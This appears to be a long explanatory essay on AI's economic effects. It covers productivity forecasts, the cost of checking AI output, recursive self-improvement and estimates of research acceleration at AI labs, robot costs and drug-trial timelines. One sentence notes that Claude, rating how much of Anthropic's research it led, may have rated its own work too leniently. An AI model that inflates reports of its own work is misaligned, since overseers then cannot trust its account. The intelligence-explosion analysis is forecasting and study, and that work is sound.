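### From Acemoglu's 0.66 per cent to the 2026 scenarios

Until recently the best-known estimate was much lower. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years, or about 0.06 per cent a year, according to *Contra Acemoglu on AI*. Acemoglu multiplied the share of tasks that AI would affect by the average saving on each. According to Outside the Beltway's *A Bullish View of AI That's Not So Bullish*, Acemoglu assumed, partly on the basis of research from 2023, that AI could do only about 5 per cent of tasks more cheaply than workers. A total of 0.66 per cent implies an average saving of about 13 per cent on those tasks.

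Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of these inputs and, as Jones and Tonetti report, estimated 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times Acemoglu's figure. The disagreement was about facts that have since changed. By Todd's count, workers were already using AI for 5.7 per cent of their tasks at the end of 2025, more than Acemoglu assumed for the whole decade, although using AI for a task does not always lower its cost. Acemoglu's figure is now mainly useful as a record of what a careful economist could defend on the evidence available in 2023.

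In a paper the Anthropic Institute published in September 2026, Korinek and his co-authors describe three scenarios for the American economy up to 2030 instead of choosing one set of inputs. They don't assign a probability to any of the scenarios. Anthropic sells AI, so it has an interest in how people see the results, but the paper states its assumptions and an online tool lets readers change them.

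| Scenario | Output in 2030, compared with no AI | Effect on work by 2030 | Similar forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher | Unemployment up 0.1 percentage points | Acemoglu's, which is slightly lower |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher | Cognitive employment down 4% | Aghion and Bunel's; several from banks and consultants in 2023 |
| Extreme | 32% higher | Nearly one in five cognitive workers unemployed | *AI 2027* |

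According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), in the modest scenario people use AI for 4 per cent of tasks in 2030, and AI adds less than half a percentage point to yearly growth. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and the economy grows by 15 per cent a year, a rate that Moll and Imas think extremely unlikely. The 32 per cent gain is roughly in line with the simple rules. If cognitive work is a third of the economy, half of it is a sixth of the total. Making that sixth free, with σ at 0.5, raises output by 20 per cent if no workers move to the remaining tasks and 44 per cent if all the displaced workers do.

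In the extreme scenario, the most dramatic changes are in who receives the income. Labour's share falls from 60 to 45 per cent. Since output is 32 per cent higher, workers as a group earn about what they would have earned without AI (1.32 × 45/60 = 0.99), and the owners of capital receive the whole gain. Pay for cognitive work ends up 11.5 per cent below its path without AI, while pay for all other work, such as construction, ends up 34 per cent above. This is the pattern expected from the weak-link argument, in which whatever remains scarce becomes more valuable. A technology that did only office work would therefore greatly change the lives of builders and electricians by raising their pay.

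The researchers also surveyed 10,980 American adults and ran the model on their median answers. The result was close to the substantial scenario. So the public, at least when asked about AI piece by piece, does not expect a transformation on the scale of the industrial revolution by 2030.

All three scenarios leave out rapid progress in robotics. In each, research adds well under 1 per cent to labour productivity, which Korinek and colleagues call a likely lower bound because the model omits some ways automated research could speed up further automation. The scenarios barely differ before 2028 and diverge sharply only as 2030 approaches, though Korinek told Axios that the next year or two should show how quickly AI's capabilities and use are growing.

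### Whether the ceiling can move

All these calculations treat σ as a fixed number, but people can redesign their work. A kitchen firm with free plans might develop cupboards that customers can click together themselves, which would need much less fitting. Factory owners did something similar when they rebuilt their factories around electric motors. Such changes take years, so σ is probably higher over 20 years than over two. But computers have had decades of falling prices and constant redesign, and their share of income is still lower than it was in 2000. That share rose in the late 1990s, when businesses were first putting the web to use, so a technology's share of income can grow for a while even as the technology gets cheaper.

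Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that Jones and Tonetti assume new ideas improve every task at once, even though companies have strong reasons to aim research at whatever is holding them back. If fitters became the scarcest workers in the economy, whoever built a robot to do their work would make a fortune. Coey also suggests counting "digital workers" as a separate input that grows with investment, which would remove the main limit on growth in the model, the slow growth of human labour. Both changes seem reasonable for work that software can do, but for physical work they assume that research aimed at a bottleneck will succeed, which a large reward does not guarantee. Coey concedes that proposing such extensions is much easier than building them.

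Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, accepts most of the model but disputes its inputs. McCluskey expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in the later version's fast case. This is because σ stops limiting the replacement of human labour once no essential task requires it, and McCluskey expects robots to match a typical person at general work by about the end of this decade. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the industry, which is too early to show any break in the trend.

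Jones and Tonetti list some tasks that people will probably still do for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. McCluskey predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at whichever of these tasks the economy needs for growth, and that energy will then limit growth more than labour does. The evidence for this is thin, because McCluskey extends METR's time horizons to physical tasks, although METR found horizons up to 100 times shorter even for operating a computer through its screen.

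The argument also depends heavily on its qualification about which tasks growth needs. An economy of robot factories could expand without kindergartens, but parents would still want kindergartens. As factory goods became cheaper, families would spend more of their income on teachers and carers, and slow progress in those services would slow the growth of what people buy. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. McCluskey could be right about how fast machines multiply and still overestimate how quickly most people's lives improve.

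New products are harder to fit into the model. Jones and Tonetti assume a fixed list of tasks and treat inventions as better ways of doing old ones, so an ox-drawn plough and a satellite-guided tractor are both ways to till the soil. This works well for farming but less well for a product that meets a need nobody could meet before. A drug not yet invented has no cost share today, so a calculation based on software's current 2 per cent share cannot include it. Jones and Tonetti experimented with a version that allowed new products and say it gave many of the same predictions. That is plausible, because a new drug still needs factories, trials and doctors. An entirely digital product, such as a personal tutor that costs almost nothing to copy, would be less limited by such needs.

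Output figures leave out some of AI's benefits. Korinek and colleagues give no value to AI that people use at home, most of which lies outside gross domestic product. Someone who gets good free advice about a tenancy dispute is better off, but output may fall if the advice replaces a paid visit to a lawyer. Health is a larger omission, since a longer life is worth far more than the price of the pills. The economist Diane Coyle has criticised models of this kind for considering only supply. A low ceiling on output is therefore weaker evidence about how much AI will change people's lives than about how much it will enlarge the economy, though the ceiling still limits how many nurses, houses and trains people can pay for.

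### Checking as the last weak link

Even if AI could do every task, people might still have to check its work. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that this checking will become the main limit on growth. In their model, the cost of having AI do a task keeps falling as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of checking the result still depends on human time. They point out that people first adopted AI for chat, pictures and short pieces of code, all of which a person can judge in seconds. On longer tasks, companies will be tempted to skip the checks, and output may then look impressive in the statistics even though much of it is wrong or useless.

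Catalini and colleagues also expect fewer people to be good at checking AI's work. People learn to judge legal drafts by writing hundreds of bad ones, and firms that give this work to AI will train fewer juniors. Experts who record what they know for AI to learn from also make themselves easier to replace. Catalini and colleagues don't think AI can simply check AI, because similar models tend to miss the same mistakes.

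In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) argues that a person working with an AI agent still has to divide up the work, explain what is wanted, check the result and correct errors. If each of these grows in proportion to the size of the task, a project twice as large takes twice as much human effort, however capable the agent is. Even small error rates add to this effort. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete a 100-step task without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

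Even if human effort must grow in proportion to the amount of work done, output can grow a lot when each decision takes little effort. In one of Liang's simulations, a person spends 1.05 units of effort on each decision when the agent can guess nothing about what the person wants, and 0.06 when it can guess 99 per cent of it. In the second case, the same person could direct 17 times as much work. Liang acknowledges that the model assumes proportional effort rather than proving it, and says that automatic tests, or agents that learn during a task, could make that assumption false.

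Sampling could also keep the amount of checking from growing with output. A company can estimate how often its agent issues wrong refunds by checking a random selection. If the true error rate is about 5 per cent, about 1,800 checks will usually measure it to within one percentage point, whether the agent handles a hundred thousand refunds or a hundred million. People already rely on sampling for most of what they buy, such as aspirin, because nobody inspects every pill. It works when single mistakes do little harm and the cases resemble one another. It would not satisfy a bridge owner or a patient about to have surgery, who needs to know that one particular design or diagnosis is right.

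Evidence from software suggests that checking already limits output, though the limit is not yet fixed. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that coding increased far more than releases did, and Anthropic's staff are building tools to keep track of their agents, which write more than most people have time to read. If these tools prove trustworthy, the limit will rise. Where the law requires a named person to sign, as with a building's structural design or a prescription, that person's reading speed will limit output unless legislators change the rule.

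## Whether AI research can speed itself up enough to reach other fields

The estimate that free software would raise output by only a few per cent treats software as something that firms and households buy. But AI is also software, and if automated programming makes AI improve faster, most of the effect will come from what the improved AI can do in laboratories, law firms and factories. Software's 2 per cent share of output will then be a poor guide to the size of the effect.

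Much of the dispute therefore depends on recursive self-improvement. People who expect AI to transform mainly software are right only if AI cannot speed up its own research for long, or if faster research mostly makes AI better at programming and similar work.

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reply that it might not follow, because each improvement could be harder to find than the last, or research could come to depend on something AI cannot quickly supply, such as more chips.

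### How better software supplies more researchers

Economists describe the process with a model they first built for inventions in general. Applied to AI, it has four steps:

1. Researchers find ways to get more out of the same chips, for example by training a model of a given ability with less computation.
2. Once AI can do the research, better software supplies more research effort, because a company can run more or better AI researchers on the chips it already has.
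3. The extra effort improves the software again, and the cycle repeats.
4. Meanwhile, ideas get harder to find. Researchers can remove duplicated text from their training data only once, for instance, and then have to look for something less obvious.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI could run AI equivalent to 20 million human researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The leading companies now employ thousands. OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion pieces of text in a day, and a model uses about 500,000 of them on a task that would take a human researcher a working day. The estimate assumes that AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models.

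Whether such a workforce keeps accelerating depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

Suppose AI does all the research, none of the work is duplicated, and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. Each doubling of efficiency also doubles the AI workforce. If r is 0.5, each doubling needs four times as much research as the one before, so it takes twice as long. If r is 1, each doubling needs twice as much research, so the pace stays the same. If r is 2, each doubling needs only 1.41 times as much research, so it takes 71 per cent as long as the one before.

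| r | Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Length of the first four doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 12, 24, 48 and 96 months |
| 1 | 2 times | 12 months each |
| 2 | 1.41 times | 12, 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months |

If r stayed at 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 months. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure anyone in the field believes this would happen. The equation may still describe progress well until some limit it leaves out starts to matter.

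### What the estimates of r imply

The main estimates of r come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared past progress in three subfields of AI research with the number of people publishing papers in them. Their central estimates are between 1.2 and 1.9. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists them with other published estimates.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
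|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision (first study) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision (second study) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Most of the central figures are above 1, but only the range for language models excludes lower values.

Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results, which gives an r of about 1.4, and work out how quickly progress would accelerate once AI did all the research. They assume the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months, about the recent pace. Each later doubling then takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. After nine doublings, which would take about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

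One input to this calculation seems odd because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Economists usually assume that it less than doubles the pace, because researchers get in one another's way. If doubling the researchers exactly doubled the pace and r stayed the same, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months instead of 17. If r were also 1.2, it would take about three years. The conclusion would therefore hold even if the details were considerably off, but not if r were below 1.

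The estimates of r could easily be too high. Ho and Whitfill's data come from years when computing power was growing very fast, and some apparent software improvements work well only on very large computers. Chan and colleagues expect r to be lower if the supply of chips grows slowly. They also explain why r could be higher, for example because most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training.

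### Chips, data and the work left to people

Researchers have to test their ideas, and testing uses chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only a tenth of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of its models and the rest for experiments. Twenty million AI researchers sharing today's chips might spend most of their time waiting.

Epoch AI argues that this would end the acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold if software alone drove the loop. It borrows an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, which economists estimated for labour and capital in American manufacturing. If thinking and experiments each account for half the cost of research, the formula that limits a kitchen firm with free plans implies that unlimited thinking raises research effort only about fivefold (0.5^(−0.7/0.3) ≈ 5). Because ideas keep getting harder to find, progress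 eventually slows if effort cannot rise further.

The number itself is the weak point, because a factory is not much like an AI laboratory. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate for AI research, and a later attempt at one was inconclusive. In the number's favour, Epoch AI notes that of the fields it studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in computing for experiments and the fastest software progress, which suggests that experiments matter. But researchers can already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones, and if they get better at this, they will need fewer chips per idea.

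The supply of chips also isn't fixed. The world's AI computing capacity has been doubling about every seven months, and better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips. This loop is slower than the software loop and easier for outsiders to interrupt. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A shortage of chips seems more likely to limit AI progress to the pace of construction than to stop it.

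A large training run can also last three months or more. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, the ninth doubling takes only about two weeks, which would be impossible if each improvement required training a new model from scratch. Companies might avoid this delay by repeatedly improving the same model. Ord calls the time needed for each round of the loop the generation time, and he thinks forecasters have neglected it. He shows that growth can't head towards infinity by a fixed date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. Growth could still be faster than exponential, which might be enough to transform the economy.

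Data could also run short, because the supply of text on the internet is on track to grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress after 2028. Chan and colleagues expect this to matter less in AI research, because an agent can change a piece of software and quickly see whether it runs better. In biology, AI might have to wait for slower and more expensive feedback from the outside world.

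Finally, people still do some of the research, and any task that AI can't do can hold back the rest. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's own debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. Even where AI does well, there may be little left to gain. For example, Cunningham and colleagues note that low-level code that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. They expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of its software that are easy to test, after which further gains depend on progress on the rest.

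They also estimate whether the loop was already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. If software efficiency and research inputs both triple each year, as they assume, acceleration would sustain itself once each extra point on the index made research at least 15 per cent more productive. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. Engineers at Anthropic reported that AI made them about four times as productive, or 9 per cent a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true gain was twofold, each point added only about 4 per cent. But these figures are averages, and the effect was growing over the period, so the most recent points may have added considerably more.

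### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind have observed

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test results, computing and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

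Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), the figure on which the AI Futures Project based its November forecasts.

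*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the finding may not apply to messier work. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, the result most relevant to the theory. Readers can't check this result because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks, saying it could help other developers move faster.

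The acceleration is also harder to see from outside the AI labs. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but he thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that reading.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the change to AI. In early November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thought METR's report, published the same week, showed that Anthropic had already crossed it. In an amended filing on 10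 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

Anthropic has also estimated how much of its research AI leads. It divided the work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the time staff spend on it, and used its own models to rate how far AI had taken over each one. By this measure, Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026 under high-level human supervision, up from 1 per cent in March. If AI did that 26 per cent at no cost and the staff moved to the remaining tasks, research effort would rise by a factor of between 1.35 (with an elasticity of zero) and 1.83 (with an elasticity of 0.5). This range roughly fits METR's finding, but the estimate leaves out the need for chips, and Claude may have rated its own work too leniently.

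Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's October 2026 report *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. But in an interview published on 29 November, which The News International covered, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

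Both statements could be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory needs more research effort every year just to keep a steady pace, and AI may be supplying the increase. Google DeepMind may also be slower than Anthropic to hand research over to AI. Either way, one company's acceleration doesn't show that the whole industry has accelerated as much.

### Cheaper models or more capable ones

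Even a strong loop might produce only cheaper and faster models. The standard model treats more AI researchers and better AI researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His paper therefore separates two kinds of progress:

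- **Efficiency** is how much research AI produces per unit of computing on tasks it can already do. Doing the same task better also counts as efficiency.
- **Capability** is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all.

Gains in AI's efficiency can't make up for a lack of gains in its capability, or the reverse. If only efficiency improves, the company gets a lot of low-cost work on some tasks but has to wait for people to do the rest. If AI becomes more capable without becoming more efficient, the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks, and the total amount of AI research hardly grows.

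Tadepalli then estimates r for both efficiency and capability. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, so each doubling of research input has brought 1.07 doublings of efficiency, barely above the threshold. For capability, he uses METR's time horizons. He assumes that longer tasks are harder, and calculates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. After removing the part of the trend that came from larger computers, he estimates an r of 3.45 for capability.

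He ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. In 49 per cent of them, capability and efficiency both improved fast enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. In another 37 per cent, only capability did. He warns against reading the 49 per cent as a probability, because it depends on the ranges he chose. The model also leaves out the need for chips to run experiments and training, which could prevent an acceleration even when both kinds of progress are fast enough.

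Capability looks like the stronger of the two, but here it covers only AI research. An AI that could do every task at Anthropic would score 100 per cent even if it could not examine a patient or judge whether a client should settle a lawsuit. Capability's apparent strength is therefore weaker evidence than it first seems against the view that the loop will produce only cheaper models.

Improvements in efficiency alone would still affect other fields. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, estimates that the computing cost of a given piece of AI work falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. A small clinic could then afford AI that only a government can pay for now. But the clinic would be getting more of what AI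 can already do, which might not help much if its main problem is a shortage of nurses.

### From AI research to medicine and law

Cunningham and colleagues address most directly whether faster AI research would carry over to other fields. They divide AI's abilities into "narrow" ones, which help improve AI software, and "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow abilities feed back into AI research, so it can speed itself up even if the broad ones don't improve.

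Broad abilities can accelerate too only if gains in software efficiency keep improving them. Suppose each doubling of efficiency now adds 10 points to an AI's score in both programming and medical diagnosis. If diagnosis depends on patient data that nobody has collected, later doublings might add only 5 points to that score, then 2, while still adding 10 in programming. Faster doublings would then help diagnosis less and less. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow abilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term. They expect the acceleration to include mathematics, games and perhaps computational chemistry as well as programming, with slow progress in messier fields.

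This is the most coherent version of the view that AI will mainly transform software and similar work, because it allows for the possibility that AI will soon speed up its own research dramatically. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that it is also a simplification. Many of the skills of a good AI researcher, such as planning a long project or noticing that a result looks wrong, are useful to a lawyer or a doctor too. An AI working only to improve its test scores might also discover a way to learn from far fewer examples or to keep learning while it works. That would help most in fields where data are scarce, such as robotics, where a machine might need to watch a task only a few times instead of thousands.

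If better programming brings an AI company more revenue, it can also pay doctors and lawyers to produce the training data that its models lack. This could help AI reach many fields even if AI research did little to speed itself up, though only as fast as people could do the work and record it.

If faster research were already improving AI at all kinds of work, scores on work that is hard to check should also have begun to rise faster since late 2025. Scores on the index of conceptual reasoning that Cooper and colleagues published in 2026 had instead risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. This is only weak evidence against a wider acceleration, because the index has an upper limit, which makes scores harder to raise as they approach it, and because it covers companies that may not have sped up as much as Anthropic. A better test would be to give Anthropic's successive models, including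 the unreleased ones, the same legal, medical and management problems and compare their rate of improvement with METR's result for well-specified tasks.

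## Physical work, experiments and clinical trials

Even an AI that outperformed every researcher at Anthropic would need people or robots to do physical work. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) examined about 19,000 tasks in 900 American occupations. Physical tasks took up 46 per cent of working hours in that analysis, according to 최 (2026) in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* ("Robots can do 74% of physical work, but are cheaper than people at only 0.3%"). Their share of wages is probably smaller, because the workers whose tasks robots can do earn less than average. Much of science is physical too, because people have to grow cells, dose mice and recruit patients to test ideas.

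### Moravec's paradox

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that engineers could fairly easily get computers to match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but could hardly get them to match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. People now call this Moravec's paradox, and it still partly holds. AI has solved open problems in mathematics, but Anthropic found that today's robots can do little of a nurse's or a general repairer's work, even in highly controlled settings.

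Moravec's own explanation was that animals have been evolving sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while people have reasoned abstractly for a tiny fraction of that time. Catching a ball feels easier than algebra because we inherit much more of the skill it takes. The AI Futures Project points out that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, but the teenager already knows how to see, judge distances and predict what a pedestrian will do, all of which a machine must first acquire.

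Evolution can't be the whole explanation. Language is recent by evolutionary standards, yet computers handled it badly until companies could train models on the huge amount of text on the internet. That suggests data matters at least as much. A web page that explains how to fold a shirt doesn't record how hard to grip the cloth or what the fingers do when it slips. Companies now train models to turn camera images and a spoken instruction into movements, and they often have to pay people to steer robots by remote control to collect examples.

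Robots also learn slowly from their own attempts, because they can't practise faster than real time and their mistakes break things. An arm that tries one grasp every ten seconds makes 8,640 attempts a day, far fewer than a coding model can make. After training, an arm that succeeds 99 per cent of the time still fails about 86 times a day at that rate, and a person may have to sort out each failure.

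### What robots can do and what they cost

Anthropic defines robots as autonomous physical machines that sense and act, and estimates that they can already do about three-quarters of physical tasks, or 34 per cent of all working hours. Most of this ability is confined to limited settings, so the estimate does not mean the end of Moravec's paradox. The researchers sorted tasks by whether robots can do them on an assembly line designed for robots, in a fairly orderly place such as a warehouse, or in an unpredictable one such as a public road. Drivers and warehouse workers are among the most exposed. Driverless taxis already carry passengers in several cities, and robots can reportedly do 97 per cent of the work of packing goods.

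Cost limits the use of robots much more than ability does. Robots are cheaper than people for 0.3 per cent of job tasks. For example, a robot with a camera and AI can weld, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and inspects the finished joint. Automating those tasks as well would cost about five times as much as employing a person.

Robot prices have been falling by about 3 per cent a year. Anthropic calculates that, at that rate, robots will take 40 years to become cheaper than people for 10 per cent of tasks. By then, prices would be about 30 per cent of today's (0.97⁴⁰ ≈ 0.30). They would reach that level in about 12 years if they fell by 10 per cent a year, and in five to six years if they fell by 20 per cent a year.

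According to 최, cutting robot prices by another 20 per cent would raise the share of working time for which robots are cheaper to only 0.8 per cent. Higher wages would help about as little. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, pay for work such as construction ends up 34 per cent higher than it otherwise would. For an employer choosing between a robot and a builder, that is equivalent to a 25 per cent cut in the robot's price, which would probably bring the share to around 1 per cent.

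One weakness of these estimates is that they compare a robot with a worker in the job as it exists now, when the job could be redesigned to suit the robot. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they rebuilt their factories, and a welding shop could likewise bring parts to a fixed robot so that nobody needed a ladder. Building houses in factories would adapt some construction work in the same way. Makers of humanoid robots hope to avoid this rebuilding, since a machine with legs and hands could in principle use existing stairs and tools.

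Manufacturing enough robots would also take time. The United States has roughly 160 million workers, and their physical work amounts to about 74 million full-time jobs. If companies built 100,000 robots this year, each able to do one such job, and doubled production every year, they would have built 74 million in the tenth year. If production grew by 30 per cent a year, they would need until the twenty-first. Fast growth requires more motors, gearboxes, batteries and factories, most of which people still have to build. It also requires customers, and few firms will order a machine that costs five times as much as the worker it replaces.

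Robots' abilities have also improved slowly. Each year, robots have become able to do about 2 per cent of the physical work they previously couldn't. At that rate, it would take about 34 years to halve the quarter of physical work they still can't do. Better AI could speed this up, particularly if researchers find ways for robots to learn from a few demonstrations. McCluskey expects robots to match a typical person at general work by about 2030, which assumes that their abilities will improve and their prices will fall much faster than in the past.

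### The years a new drug takes

People's highest hopes for AI are in medicine, and drug development is a good case for working out how much thinking faster would help. Developing a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years, according to R&D World. *What will be left for us to work on?*, by Narayanan, attributes the same 10 to 15 years to clinical trials, but trials are usually shorter than that. Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published estimates for each stage in 2010. These are old, but they cover the whole process consistently.

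| Stage | What happens | Typical time | Share that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Researchers choose a target in the body, usually a protein, and find a molecule that acts on it | 4.5 years | 49% |
| Animal tests | They check whether the molecule is safe enough to try in people | 1 year | 31% |
| Phase 1 trial | A few dozen people, often healthy, take it so that doctors can study safety and dose | 1.5 years | 46% |
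| Phase 2 trial | Up to a few hundred patients take it, to see whether it works | 2.5 years | 66% |
| Phase 3 trial | Hundreds or thousands take it, usually against a placebo or an existing treatment | 2.5 years | 30% |
| Regulator's review | Officials examine the evidence | 1.5 years | 9% |

The stages of drug development add up to 13.5 years. If AI made discovery instant, the other stages would still take nine years, so a drug would reach patients in two-thirds of the time.

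| Change | Time for a successful drug | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 years | – |
| Discovery becomes instant | 9 years | 1.5 times |
| Discovery and animal tests become instant | 8 years | 1.7 times |
| Discovery becomes instant and everything after it takes half as long | 4.5 years | 3 times |

More recent industry figures put the trials at somewhat longer, which would make the gain from instant discovery smaller still.

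AI is already speeding up parts of discovery. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), two Claude models designed proteins to attach to 15 targets and succeeded with 14. A specialist has typically needed weeks or months for each target. Between 22 and 35 per cent of the individual designs worked, compared with the usual 10 to 15 per cent. Anthropic was testing its own product, but whether a protein binds is a fairly objective result. Binding is an early step, however, and a protein that attaches perfectly can still fail in patients because its target has little to do with the disease.

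People who expect faster progress reply that AI will also change what comes after discovery, and their best argument is that it could make fewer drugs fail in trials. By Paul's figures, only about 12 per cent of drugs that enter trials reach the market, and most of the failures happen in phase 2, when researchers test whether the drug works. If better targets chosen by AI doubled the phase 2 success rate from 34 to 68 per cent, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs. Each successful drug would still take as long to get through its trials, but patients with a disease that has few candidate drugs might wait much less, because a failure can set researchers back several years.

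Better drugs would also allow smaller trials. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and sample-size calculations support his argument. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a small benefit (0.2 standard deviations), a trial needs about 390 patients per group. If the benefit is twice as large, about 100 per group are enough. That would save a lot of time because, as Blekhman points out in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, recruiting people for a clinical study takes years, and longer if they need to have a rare characteristic.

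Ruling out rare harms takes about as many people for a highly effective drug as for a mediocre one. If 3,000 people take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. Some harms also take years to appear.

Regulators could change the rules, as they did to some extent for COVID vaccines. Vaccine makers overlapped their trial phases, and governments paid for production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. The disease was also spreading so fast that trials with tens of thousands of volunteers produced answers within months, which would not happen with a slow disease such as dementia. A more drastic change, selling drugs after phase 2 and studying them in use, would save 2.5 years. But by Paul's figures, three in ten of those drugs would have failed phase 3, so patients would be taking many drugs that were ineffective or harmful.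 AI could help regulators spot these drugs early, but it couldn't determine how much risk the public should accept.

### More ideas than laboratories can test

Surveys suggest that a bottleneck similar to the one in drug trials has already appeared earlier in the research process, in laboratories. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, they reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. They used specialised models, such as those that predict protein shapes, about as much as coding assistants, which is some evidence against the idea that AI has helped science mainly through software.

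About 41 per cent also said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research in the past two years. Gamble (2026) reports in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that nearly a quarter of all the scientists named physical experiments or data collection as the constraint, as did closer to a third of those in the physical sciences and engineering.

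Checking AI's output takes up some of the time saved. Of the scientists who save time, 89 per cent spend more than a tenth of it on checking and 46 per cent spend more than a quarter. Most of them probably still save a lot of time, since a quarter of seven hours, for example, is an hour and three-quarters. The burden is greatest in health and the life sciences, where a biologist who wants to check a prediction about a protein has to make the protein and test it. Zitnik (2026) explains in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that AI made progress on old mathematical problems by generating and scoring huge numbers of candidate solutions, because each check cost almost nothing. A biomedical test is slow and expensive, and often gives only part of the answer.

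Hall notes that the researchers recruited scientists for the survey through online panels, which may have attracted keen users of AI. The backlog could also grow even if scientists were testing more ideas than ever, because it grows whenever they produce ideas faster than they test them. Nobody assessed whether the waiting ideas were any good, although Codreanu told Gamble that many seemed worth considering.

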